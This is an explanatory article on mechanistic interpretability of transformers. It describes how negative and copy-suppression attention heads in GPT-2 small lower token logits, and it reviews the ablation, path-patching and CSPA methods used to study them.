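# Suppression heads, copy suppression and negative components in transformer circuits

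## How a component lowers a token's score, and what prevention means

Given some text, a language model such as GPT-2 scores every possible next word. Some parts of the model raise particular scores and others lower them, and a few of those that lower scores do so for the right answer. Researchers have found such parts among attention heads, single neurons and whole layers, and call them suppression heads, negative heads or negative components, depending on the researcher and what is being measured. The best-studied behaviour is copy suppression, in which a head finds an earlier occurrence of a word that the model is about to predict and lowers that word's score.

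The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its weights and internal activity. Words like "negative" and "inhibition" mean different things in different papers, and understanding the arithmetic clears up most of the confusion.

### From the residual stream to a probability

GPT-2 is a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words drawn from a vocabulary of 50,257. It turns each token into a vector (a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each position separately.

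Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector, so at any depth the vector is the original embedding plus everything that earlier components have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It describes components as "reading" from the stream and "writing" to it, and these terms are now common. Reading means multiplying the stream by a weight matrix, and writing means adding a vector to it.

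After the last layer the model rescales the sum and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score per token, the logit. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write this out in full; leaving aside a learned gain on each coordinate, it comes to

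```
logit(t) = (1/σ) × sum over components c of [ output(c) · u(t) ]
```

where u(t) is the unembedding direction of token t and σ is the rescaling factor. A component lowers a token's logit when the dot product of its output with u(t) is negative. At the level of arithmetic there is nothing more to suppression than that. One complication is that σ depends on the whole stream, so removing one component slightly changes the scale of all the others. McGrath and colleagues hold σ at its value from the normal run, which makes the contributions add up exactly.

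The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Suppose only two tokens matter, "love" with a logit of 3 and "war" with a logit of 2. "War" has probability e²/(e³ + e²), or 0.27. If a component subtracts 2 from the logit of "love", the logits become 1 and 2, and the probability of "war" rises to 0.73. "War" is now the model's top prediction, although its own logit has not changed. With a full vocabulary, the lost probability spreads over all the other tokens in proportion to the probabilities they already had.

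Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit changes no probability, and raising every logit but one has the same effect as lowering that one by the same amount. McGrath and colleagues therefore subtract the average logit before measuring anything, so that "lower" means lower relative to the rest of the vocabulary.

### The two halves of an attention head

At each position, an attention head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one. The weights add up to one, and a head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight. The head then writes a weighted mixture of vectors that it has computed from those positions. Elhage and colleagues showed that this splits into two operations that one can study apart:

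```
weights A = softmax( query · key )           (QK circuit)
output at i = sum over j of A(i,j) × W_OV x(j)    (OV circuit)
```

The QK circuit determines where the head attends by comparing a query vector, computed from the current position, with a key vector computed from each candidate position. The OV circuit determines what the head writes when it attends there. It is a fixed matrix, and multiplying it by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other gives a table with a row and a column for every token. Each entry is the change in one token's logit when the head attends to a given token. The diagonal entries show how attending to a token changes that token's own logit, so the head copies tokens with positive entries and suppresses those with negative entries.

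Attention weights are never negative, so the OV circuit determines whether a head raises or lowers the logit of the token it attends to, and attention sets only how strongly. In a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, judging by the eigenvalues of their OV circuits (positive eigenvalues suggest copying but do not prove it). They also reported hints of components that do the reverse. Some heads had large negative eigenvalues and attended mainly to the current token, and some MLP neurons had output weights pointing nearly opposite to their input weights. They guessed that these heads and neurons clear old information out of the residual stream to make room.

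In deeper models the table is only an approximation, because by the later layers a position's vector holds information about much more than its own token. Earlier layers can also affect the QK circuit, since a component that writes into the residual stream can change a later head's query or key, and therefore where that head attends.

### Lenses, ablations and paths

*interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the logit lens, the simplest way to see what a model is computing partway through. The lens applies the final unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as though the model had stopped there. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word ranks first in the intermediate scores only in the very last layers. Applying the lens to the output of a single head or layer gives that component's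 contribution to each logit.

nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only part of what the activations contain. It also fails outright on some models. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, could not get plausible predictions out of BLOOM or GPT-Neo with it, and they add that even where it seems to work, different layers may represent the same feature differently.

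Ablation measures the effect of removing a component's output, and different ways of removing it can give different results. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found its results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the output's usual average value. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts and so removes only what varies between those prompts. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on another prompt. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts because any single substitute gave erratic results.

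An ablation can change the output by more than one route, and McGrath and colleagues separate the routes with definitions from the theory of causal models:

- The total effect is the change in the output when everything downstream reacts freely.
- The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps the value it had in the normal run.
- The indirect effect is the change when the component itself keeps its normal value and everything downstream behaves as though someone had ablated it.

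The direct and total effects of an ablation can differ widely, as a made-up example shows. An early head adds 2 to the logit of "love", and a later component responds by subtracting 1.5, so together they contribute 0.5. Ablating the early head leaves the later component with nothing to respond to, and their combined contribution falls to 0. The direct effect of the ablation is −2, the indirect effect is +1.5 and the total effect is −0.5. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that the early head hardly matters. The lens, applied to a single component, measures the direct effect, while ordinary ablation measures the total effect.

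Wang and colleagues devised path patching to isolate one path at a time. It needs two prompts, an original and an altered version that lacks the information of interest. The method first runs the model on both and stores all the activations. It then reruns the original prompt with one chosen head set to its value from the altered prompt and every other attention head locked to its value from the original. This run shows what a receiver, such as another head's query or the final residual stream, would get if only the chosen head had changed. A last run on the original prompt gives the receiver that value and lets everything after it react. The change in the model's score is the effect of the chosen head along that path.

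Wang and colleagues lock the heads but recompute the MLPs, so what they call a "direct" effect can include the response of later MLP layers, unlike a direct effect as McGrath and colleagues define it. The difference matters when later MLPs counteract what a head has written.

### The indirect object task

Much of the research on negative components starts from a small task that Wang and colleagues call indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". IO (indirect object) is the correct name, which appears once. S (subject) is the repeated name, and S1 and S2 are its two occurrences. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects to make their prompts, and studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each.

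The main score is the logit difference, the logit of IO minus the logit of S. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and gave IO a higher logit than S 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of IO over S. The average probability of IO was only 49%, because other words also received some of the probability.

The IOI ablations averaged over reference prompts with three unrelated names in place of the two. In every ordinary IOI prompt, one name occurs twice, and solving the task requires that information. Averaging over ordinary prompts would have preserved it.

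### Three meanings of inhibition

Papers on these circuits use "inhibit", "suppress" and "negative" for at least three effects. A component may lower a particular token's logit, lower the score on the task, or reduce another head's attention to a position. The IOI circuit contains heads of each kind, so the three effects are easy to confuse.

Lowering a logit and lowering the task score come apart as soon as one writes down the subtraction. With "Mary" correct and "John" wrong:

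| What the component adds directly | Lowers a token's logit? | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to "John" | yes | +1 |
| −1 to "Mary" | yes | −1 |
| −1 to both names | yes | 0 |
| +1 to "John" | no | −1 |

Whether a component counts as negative depends partly on the score the researcher picked. Suppose the score is the logit difference, meaning the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A component that subtracts from the "John" logit is suppressing a token, but it raises the score and helps with the task. A component that adds to the "John" logit lowers the score, so it counts as negative even though it suppresses nothing. A component that subtracts equally from both logits leaves the difference unchanged. It would count as negative if the score were the probability of "Mary", because the other words in the vocabulary would become more likely relative to both names.

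Wang and colleagues' appendix contains a probable real example. After disabling the name movers, the heads that normally copy the correct name, they looked for heads that now raised the logit difference, and kept eight. One of these, head 9.7 (layer 9, head 7, counting from zero), attends to S2 and, in their words, "writes negatively". Lowering the wrong name's logit raises the difference, which would explain why this head was selected. The evidence is thin, though, because they did not study this head closely, and the paper's main text describes one of the eight as copying S2, which would lower the difference.

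The four S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues found work by changing attention. They attend from the end of the prompt mainly to the second "John", and they write a vector that changes the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". This raises the logit difference without the S-inhibition heads having to write against the logit of "John" themselves. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs that marked the wrong name by both identity and position, the name movers copied "John" instead, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16.

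The circuit also contains negative name movers, which attend to a name and lower its logit. Because they attend to the correct name, they also lower the task score, so they are negative in both senses.

### Prevention and double prevention

An event prevents another by stopping it from happening. In double prevention, an event stops something that would have stopped something else. The term comes from the philosopher Ned Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation*. Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, discusses the example of pulling a gun's trigger, which removes the catch holding back the spring. Philosophers disagree over whether a double preventer always causes what it allows, but on either view, what it allows depends on it in the same way.

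Miao (2023), in *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models*, gives the example of a bodyguard who shoots an assassin before the assassin can shoot the victim. A structural model states how each variable's value follows from the others, with 1 for "happens" and 0 for "does not happen":

```
Assassin = not Bodyguard
Survive  = not Assassin
```

When Bodyguard is 1, Assassin is 0 and Survive is 1. If we set Bodyguard to 0 and recompute the equations, Assassin becomes 1 and Survive becomes 0. Survive depends positively on Bodyguard because both links between them are negative. McGrath and colleagues treat a transformer as a structural model whose variables are its activations, so an ablation likewise changes one variable and recomputes the rest.

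The two equations take for granted that an assassin is on hand and that the victim would otherwise live. Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, spell out a fuller version of the pattern, in which the final event needs a push of its own. Carried over to the bodyguard, it reads:

```
Shot    = Assassin and not Bodyguard
Survive = Healthy and not Shot
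```

Removing a bodyguard changes nothing on a day with no assassin. A bodyguard also cannot save a victim who is already dying of something else, because a double preventer only stops interference with a process that other components must supply. An experimenter who ablates a double preventer on prompts that lack either the interference or the process will find no effect, and may wrongly conclude that the component does nothing.

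Miao describes a variant in which the assassin poisons the victim's cup and the bodyguard adds an antidote, so that Survive = (not Poison) or Antidote. The victim survives in both examples, but in the shooting the intermediate event never happened, whereas here the poison is in the cup and the antidote cancels its effect. Both arrangements can occur in a transformer. One component can change what a later component writes, for instance by shifting its attention, or two components can write opposing vectors into the same sum. Ablating the first component and measuring the second's output distinguishes the two cases, because that output changes only if the first component was acting on the second.

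## The first negative heads, found in 2022

Researchers first found suppressing heads in 2022, while studying other things. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic were studying heads that continue repeated text for *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) when they noticed a few heads in their largest models that seemed to do the reverse. Later that year, Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research traced how GPT-2 small solves the IOI task and found two heads that lower the logit of the correct name.

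### Heads that continue a pattern, and heads that oppose it

An induction head completes the sequence [A][B] … [A] with [B], whatever tokens A and B are. Olsson and colleagues used the opening of a Harry Potter book as one of their examples. In it, "Dursley" comes after "Mrs" twice, so when "Mrs" appears a third time, an induction head raises the logit of "Dursley". But the third name is "Potter", and the model became worse at predicting it once induction heads had formed.

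The mechanism takes two heads. At first, the position of "Dursley" holds no information about the word before it. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one position back and copies what it finds, so the position of "Dursley" then records that "Mrs" came just before. At the next "Mrs", the induction head's query matches that record, the head attends to "Dursley", and its OV circuit raises the logit of "Dursley". The mechanism needs at least two layers because the previous-token head has to write the record before the induction head can read it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces the mechanism to a network with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLPs.

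Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by what they do on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where a head cannot rely on words that usually go together. An induction head must show prefix matching, meaning that it attends to the token that came after the earlier occurrence of the current token. It must also copy, meaning that it raises the logit of the token it attends to. They scored each property separately:

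- For prefix matching, they repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and averaged the share of attention that a head gave to the token an induction head should attend to.
- For copying, they took a sequence of 25 random tokens and converted the head's output to logits. They subtracted the average, set every negative value to zero, and computed how much of the remaining increase went to the attended token. They then rescaled the result so that 1 means the head raises only the attended token and −1 means it raises only others.

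Most heads that scored high on prefix matching also scored high on copying. However, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reported a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores in a list of open questions. The paper called them "anti-copying prefix-search" heads, and later researchers call them anti-induction heads. At the third "Mrs", such a head would attend to "Dursley" as an induction head does, but would lower the logit for "Dursley".

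These heads appeared only in models with more than 16 layers. The team's main series had six models, from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion, and only two of them, with 24 and 40 layers, were that deep. Those two have 1,152 and 1,600 heads, but the published plots show a sample of only about 100 from each, weighted toward heads with high prefix-matching scores, so they don't show how common anti-induction heads are. The team also ran no ablations on models of this size, because the compute needed to ablate every head grows faster than the model does, so they could not say what effect removing such a head has.

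The copying score is weaker evidence of suppression than its sign suggests. Because it discards every value below the average, it shows that a head mostly raises other tokens, but not how much the head lowers the token it attends to. Measuring the head's effect on that token's logit directly would be better evidence, and Wang and colleagues later did this for GPT-2 small.

A head can be negative without suppressing anything, as another item on the list of open questions shows. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Removing induction heads normally reduces this advantage, but removing one particular induction head from a six-layer model increased it. That head is negative by this measure, yet by definition it raises the logits of the tokens it attends to. The measure is also easy to skew. In small models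 without MLPs, removing most of the heads that were *not* induction heads increased the advantage too, apparently because copying helps a model more when its ordinary predictions are worse.

Tests on random tokens also cover only word-for-word copying. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) separated heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy whole words by their meaning. When they ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. A test on random tokens could easily miss a head that opposes copying by meaning.

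### How GPT-2 small finds the right name

The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, in seven groups. Together, these heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", most of the early computation happens at the second "John".

Duplicate-token heads (0.1 and 3.0) attend from the second "John" to the first and output its position. Two induction heads (5.5 and 6.9), which rely on previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11), attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". In ordinary text this would help the model predict "went" again, but in the IOI circuit later heads use the output to detect that "John" has occurred before, and where. Wang and colleagues did not work out how an induction head's output comes to carry this information.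 Three more heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) have similar but less distinct attention patterns.

The S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) collect this information at the final "to", where the model predicts the name. On average, they give about half their attention to the second "John". Their output at "to" contains two signals for the name movers. A token signal identifies the name to avoid, and a position signal identifies the position to avoid, whichever name is there.

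To separate the signals, Wang and colleagues ran the model on ordinary IOI prompts but replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. Swapping the positions of the two names in the first clause inverted the position signal, for example, and using unrelated names made the token signal random. The logit difference changed as follows:

| Token signal | Position signal correct | Position signal inverted |
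|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results, with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

```
logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token
```

Each signal counts as 1 when correct and −1 when inverted, and a random token signal counts as 0. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal. When the token signal is correct but the position signal is inverted, the model scores "John" higher on average.

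The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs on prompts with altered positions produced at least 88% of the drop caused by altering the S-inhibition heads. Using prompts that changed the repeated name but kept the positions produced less than 8% of that drop. The S-inhibition heads presumably get the name itself from the second "John", which they attend to.

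The signal seems to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John" rather than their absolute positions in the text. When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition outputs with those from prompts with a longer opening but the same distance between the names, the logit difference hardly changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, later found a single direction in the model's activations that carries the position information. They also found a misleading direction inside an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. Changing the activations along that direction changed the model's answer, but only by switching on a normally inactive pathway.

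The name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) perform the last step. They attend from the final "to" to the names and copy what they attend to. The S-inhibition signals enter their queries and steer their attention away from "John", so their attention to "Mary" averages 0.59. When Wang and colleagues removed these signals from the queries, attention shifted back toward the first "John".

If the circuit works by detecting repetition, repeating the correct name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tried prompts with an extra sentence in the middle, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead had no such effect, so the errors came from repeating "Mary" and not from the extra sentence itself. Wang and colleagues concede that someone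 could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

### Two heads that write against the answer

Wang and colleagues found all this by starting from the logits and working back. For each head, they used path patching to replace the head's contribution from the final position to the logits with its contribution on a prompt with three unrelated names. If the head had been raising the logit of "Mary" relative to "John", the logit difference should fall. It fell sharply for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which is how they found the name movers, and rose sharply for heads 10.7 and 11.10.

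A rise alone does not show that a head lowers the correct name's logit, because a head that raised the logit of "John" would produce the same result. The attention patterns and outputs of heads 10.7 and 11.10 showed that they attend to the names much as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers.

Wang and colleagues then used the heads' weights to check whether the heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name's position, just after the first MLP layer, and multiplied it by a head's OV matrix. This gives what the head would write if it attended only to that position. They converted the result to logits and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which it was. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20%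 for an average head.

The negative copy score repeats the calculation with the sign of the OV matrix flipped. This reverses the ranking, so a name in the top five is one of the five tokens whose logits the real head lowers most. The negative name movers scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

The negative copy score does not measure where a head attends or how strongly its output affects the final prediction, but it does rule out some alternative explanations. Path patching lets later MLPs react to the change, so they might have caused some of the rise in the logit difference, whereas the copy score involves no later layers. The score also does not depend on which name is correct. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 would lower the logit of almost any name they attended to, and they lower that of the correct name in IOI because they attend to it.

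Even if the 12% figure for an average head includes 10.7 and 11.10, two heads out of 144 can account for only about 1.4 of those 12 points. Other heads must therefore also be able to strongly lower the logits of names, although the score doesn't measure how often they attend to names.

S-inhibition heads and negative name movers are easy to confuse by name, but they have opposite effects on the task. S-inhibition heads help the model answer correctly by redirecting the name movers' attention. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, which is usually the correct answer, "Mary". The isolated circuit has a logit difference of about 3.10. Knocking out all four S-inhibition heads reduces it to 0.24, while knocking out both negative name movers raises it to 4.07.

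### What nobody could explain at the end of 2022

Wang and colleagues guessed that training produces heads that work against the right answer because these heads help the model hedge and so avoid large losses when the model is wrong. Olsson and colleagues asked what could be learned from their anti-copying heads but offered no explanation for them.

There was already evidence that the two discoveries were related. Wang and colleagues had also run GPT-2 small on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens, and measured how far each head's output pointed toward the correct next token. The outputs of most name movers pointed toward that token, while those of the negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, pointed away from it. The negative heads' behavior was therefore not specific to names or indirect objects.

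*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explicitly connected anti-induction heads with negative name movers. It compared how strongly heads in GPT-2, Pythia and other models opposed the repeated pattern on random tokens with how strongly they suppressed names in IOI. Among heads that did both, the two scores correlated strongly, and head 10.7 ranked highest on both. The correlation excludes heads that did only one of the two, so it does not establish that every anti-induction head is also a negative name mover. But 10.7 is in GPT-2 small, which has only 12 layers, so the 16-layer threshold in Anthropic's models was not a general rule.

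Wang and colleagues also left large parts of the IOI circuit unexplained, including why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do and what the MLPs contribute. Knocking out any single MLP after the first had little effect, but knocking them all out together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, they again found a small set of heads with large direct effects on the logits, but some of these heads did not attend to either name.

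The most puzzling gap was why the negative heads attend where they do. Prefix matching cannot explain it. In the IOI example the current token is "to", and the word after the earlier "to" is "the", so a head that only searched for a repeated prefix would attend to "the" and lower its logit. Head 10.7 attends to "Mary" instead. A clue came from the experiment that revealed the backup name movers, heads that take over the copying when the usual name movers are missing. When the name movers were knocked out, 10.7's direct effect on the logit difference changed from negative to positive even though the prompt was the same, so the head's behavior depended on what other heads had already written to the residual stream.

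## Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small, explained in 2023

In 2023, McDougall and colleagues worked out why head 10.7 attends to "Mary". The name movers in layer 9 raise the logit of "Mary" before the head runs, and 10.7 attends to earlier words that the model is about to predict, whether or not they are names. McDougall and colleagues argue that copy suppression is the head's main role across GPT-2 small's training data. If they are right, negative name movers and anti-induction heads are the same kind of head, observed on different tasks.

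### From "love and love" to "love and war"

Their main example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". With 10.7 ablated, GPT-2 small predicts "love" again. The head prevents this in three steps, all at the position of "and":

1. Components in earlier layers copy "love" from the prompt and raise its logit. When the residual stream reaches layer 10, it therefore points partly along the unembedding direction of "love".
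2. Head 10.7 computes its query from that stream. The query matches the key at the position of "love", so the head attends there.
3. The head's OV circuit turns what it reads at "love" into a vector that points against the unembedding direction of "love". Adding this vector to the stream lowers the logit of "love", and "war" becomes the top prediction.

Other components have already given "war" a high logit, so the head can make it the top prediction just by lowering the logit of "love" below that of "war".

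Copy suppression happens only when earlier components predict a word that already appears in the prompt. If "love" is in the prompt but no earlier component predicts it, the head's query doesn't match it. If earlier components predict a word that isn't in the prompt, the head has no occurrence of it to attend to and doesn't suppress the prediction.

The head also suppresses copying in ordinary web text. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", it lowers the logit for "Adobe", and the correct next word is "passwords". After "successfully stopped cocaine and", it lowers the logit for "cocaine", and the correct next word is "alcohol".

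### How often the head does this

McDougall and colleagues used OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training text, to study what 10.7 does outside hand-picked prompts. They measured the head's usefulness by its effect on the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. A lower loss means a better prediction. They mean-ablated the head, looked for predictions whose loss rose, and sampled from the 5% that the head affected most. This 5% accounts for half of the head's loss-reducing effect across the dataset.

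They counted a prediction as copy suppression if it met three conditions, one for each step:

- Just before 10.7, the model's ten most likely next tokens, as measured with the logit lens, included one that had already appeared in the text.
- That token was one of the two that 10.7 attended to most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits 10.7 lowered most.

In the sample, 80% of predictions met all three. The sample contains only predictions that the head improved a lot, so this figure doesn't cover the other 95% of predictions, or any that the head made worse.

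Across OpenWebText, head 10.7 lowers the loss on average, but it raises the loss on almost as many predictions as it lowers it on. Most heads in GPT-2 Small's last three layers also have harmful direct effects on more than a quarter of predictions. Heads 8.10 and 9.5 harm the majority of predictions but still help on average.

McDougall and colleagues also ablated the direct path from head 10.7 to the logits separately from the paths through later components, and found that the direct path accounts for most of the head's effect on the loss. Up to half of the remaining effect passes through head 11.10, which also performs copy suppression. They therefore concentrated on 10.7's direct effect on the logits, which the results below describe.

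### Which tokens the head suppresses

Wang and colleagues had used the weights of 10.7 to show that it would lower the logits of almost any name. McDougall and colleagues extended the test to the whole vocabulary. They computed the table

```
OV table = W_U · W_OV · MLP0(W_E)
```

where W_E is the embedding matrix, MLP0 is the first MLP layer, W_OV is the head's OV matrix and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Each column stands for one attended token, and its diagonal entry is the effect on that token's own logit.

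The table includes the first MLP because later layers of GPT-2 small seem to identify tokens by this MLP's output instead of by the raw embedding. McDougall and colleagues call this output the effective embedding. To check whether the model still needs the raw embedding, they subtracted it from the residual stream just after the first MLP. The average loss over 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

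The diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column for 84.70% of tokens, compared with about 0.02% if the entries were in random order. It was in the lowest 5% of its column for 98.86% of tokens.

Such a table is only an approximation, so McDougall and colleagues also looked at cases in OpenWebText where head 10.7 gave an earlier token more than 10% of its attention. In 78.24% of these cases, that token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most, which is close to the figure from the weights.

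Many of the exceptions are function words, and the least suppressed tokens include "of", "that", "their", "the", "in" and "to". The 84.70% figure understates the importance of these exceptions because it weights every token in the vocabulary equally, while function words make up a large part of any text. The pattern also fits the idea that the head opposes copying. One "Beijing" in a text makes another more likely, but one "the" has little effect on whether "the" will come next, so copying it in earlier components would do little to improve predictions. The number of exceptions is unclear. An appendix puts them at 3,724 tokens, or about 7% of the vocabulary, but the 84.70% figure implies about 7,700, and the appendix doesn't explain the difference.

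The head often suppresses other forms of a word along with the one it attends to. In 42% of the cases from real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a related form of the attended one, with different capitalization, pluralization, ending or leading space. For example, in a text about America's private "prisons", the head attends to "prisons" while suppressing "prison".

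Some of this is expected, because related tokens have similar unembedding directions, so a vector that points against one partly points against the other. But the average cosine similarity between the attended token and the most suppressed one was only 0.52 (1 would mean identical directions). If similarity were the only cause, the attended token should have been the most suppressed. McDougall and colleagues suggest that "semantic copy suppression" would be a better name for what the head does.

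### What makes the head attend to a token

A table for the QK circuit tests the second step:

```
QK table = W_U · W_QK · MLP0(W_E)
```

W_QK is the matrix that compares queries with keys. Each row uses one token's unembedding direction as the query, as though the model were predicting only that token. Each column uses one token's effective embedding as the key, as though that token appeared earlier in the text. Each entry is the attention score the head would give the column's token while the model was predicting the row's token.

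If the head attends to the token that the model is predicting, the largest entry in each row should be on the diagonal. This was true for 95.72% of rows.

That result could have a simpler explanation. GPT-2 small has tied embeddings, meaning that it uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so "love" has the same vector as an input and as a prediction. A head that attended to earlier copies of the *current* token, as duplicate-token heads do, might match similar vectors and produce large diagonal entries too.

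To rule this out, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the table using effective embeddings as the queries, which represent the current token instead of the predicted one. The diagonal entries ranked much lower in their rows, so 10.7 is not simply matching a token with itself. Head 3.0, a duplicate-token head in the IOI circuit, matched much more strongly when the query was an effective embedding. The name movers matched poorly with every kind of query and key the team tried, and their best median rank was 561.

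The QK table ranks tokens, but it can't show how much attention a token gets. In a real prompt, the attention to "love" also depends on how well the other tokens match the query.

### Removing everything except copy suppression

Both tables use artificial inputs, with one token in the query and one in the key. McDougall and colleagues devised copy-suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA) to measure how much of the head's behavior on real text the three steps account for. CSPA removes everything head 10.7 does except copy suppression. If the model's predictions hardly change, copy suppression must account for most of what the head does.

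CSPA restricts the vectors that the head writes from each position in two ways:

- The OV restriction projects each vector onto the unembedding direction of the token it came from and keeps the result only if it is negative. From the position of "love", the head can then lower the logit of "love", but anything else it would have written is gone.
- The QK restriction keeps the vectors from only 5% of the earlier tokens, those that the model rates most likely to come next according to the logit lens. It replaces the vectors from all other positions with averages.

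In "All's fair in love and", the vector from "love" survives, reduced to its effect along the direction of "love".

McDougall and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

```
D(P, Q) = sum over tokens t of P(t) × log( P(t) / Q(t) )
```

P is the model's normal distribution over next tokens, and Q is its distribution after the ablation. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. They averaged it over OpenWebText for CSPA and for an ordinary mean ablation of the head's direct effect, and defined

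```
effect explained = 1 − D(CSPA) / D(mean ablation)
```

A score of 100% would mean that CSPA leaves the predictions unchanged, and 0% would mean that it changes them as much as removing the head's whole direct effect.

| What the ablation restricts | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| What the head writes (OV) | 81.1% |
| Which tokens it can write from (QK) | 95.2% |
| Both (CSPA) | 76.9% |

Most of the shortfall comes from the OV restriction, so 10.7 usually gets its information from tokens that the model considers likely, but its output does more than reduce those tokens' own logits. Some of the remainder is probably copy suppression in a looser sense. For example, when the head attends to "prisons" and suppresses "prison", the OV restriction keeps only the part of the output along the direction of "prisons".

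CSPA also explains a larger share of the head's effect when that effect is larger. McDougall and colleagues sorted the predictions into 100 groups by how much mean-ablating the head changed them. In the group with the largest changes, CSPA explained 88.1% of the effect.

### What 76.9% means

McDougall and colleagues say the result shows that at least 76.9% of the head's role is copy suppression. This is a share of the average change in the predictions, not of the occasions on which the head performs copy suppression, so a few predictions that change a lot count for more than many that hardly change. The paper reports the figure only for 10.7, although *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a blog post about the paper by McDougall, Conmy and Rushing, applies it to 11.10 as well.

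The score also does not mean that CSPA preserves 76.9% of the head's effect on the logits. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so halving the change cuts the divergence to about a quarter. In the earlier example of a model that chooses only between "love" and "war", a component subtracts 2 from the logit of "love", which gives "war" a probability of 0.73. Removing the component produces a divergence of 0.46. Keeping half of the subtraction reduces the divergence to 0.11, which counts as 76% of the effect explained. An ablation can score about as well as CSPA did while losing half of the suppression.

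Other measures give different results. When McDougall and colleagues used the loss in place of KL divergence, the answer depended on how they averaged it:

| Measure | Effect explained by CSPA |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Average change in loss | 82% |
| Average absolute change in loss | 45% |

If CSPA makes one prediction too good and another too bad by the same amount, the two errors cancel in the average change in loss. The absolute change counts both, so it is the stricter measure.

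The squaring described above could account for much of the gap between 76.9% and 45%. If CSPA left errors about half as large as those from removing the head, it would score about 75% on KL divergence and about 50% on absolute loss. McDougall and colleagues point to another cause, which is that KL divergence mostly reflects tokens that already have a high probability. If the correct next token is very unlikely and the head lowers its probability from one in a million to one in two million, the loss rises noticeably but the KL divergence hardly changes. CSPA tends to discard such effects because it keeps only what the head writes from tokens to which the model gives a high probability.

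CSPA also does better on absolute loss where the head matters most, explaining 73.3% in the group of predictions with the most extreme changes in loss. The low overall figure seems to come largely from the many predictions on which the head helps little.

Zero is also a generous baseline for head 10.7's score of 76.9%. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same restrictions to every head in layers 9 to 11, many heads that have nothing to do with copy suppression scored above 50%. Head 10.7 scored highest, so the measure does distinguish it from the others. But its 26.9-point margin over 50% is a better indication of copy suppression than its full score.

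The QK restriction is also loose. In a text of 1,000 tokens, it leaves 50 positions (5%), and the head keeps its normal attention weights on all of them. The score of 95.2% shows that 10.7 mostly uses tokens the model considers likely, but not that a token's predicted probability determines how much attention it gets.

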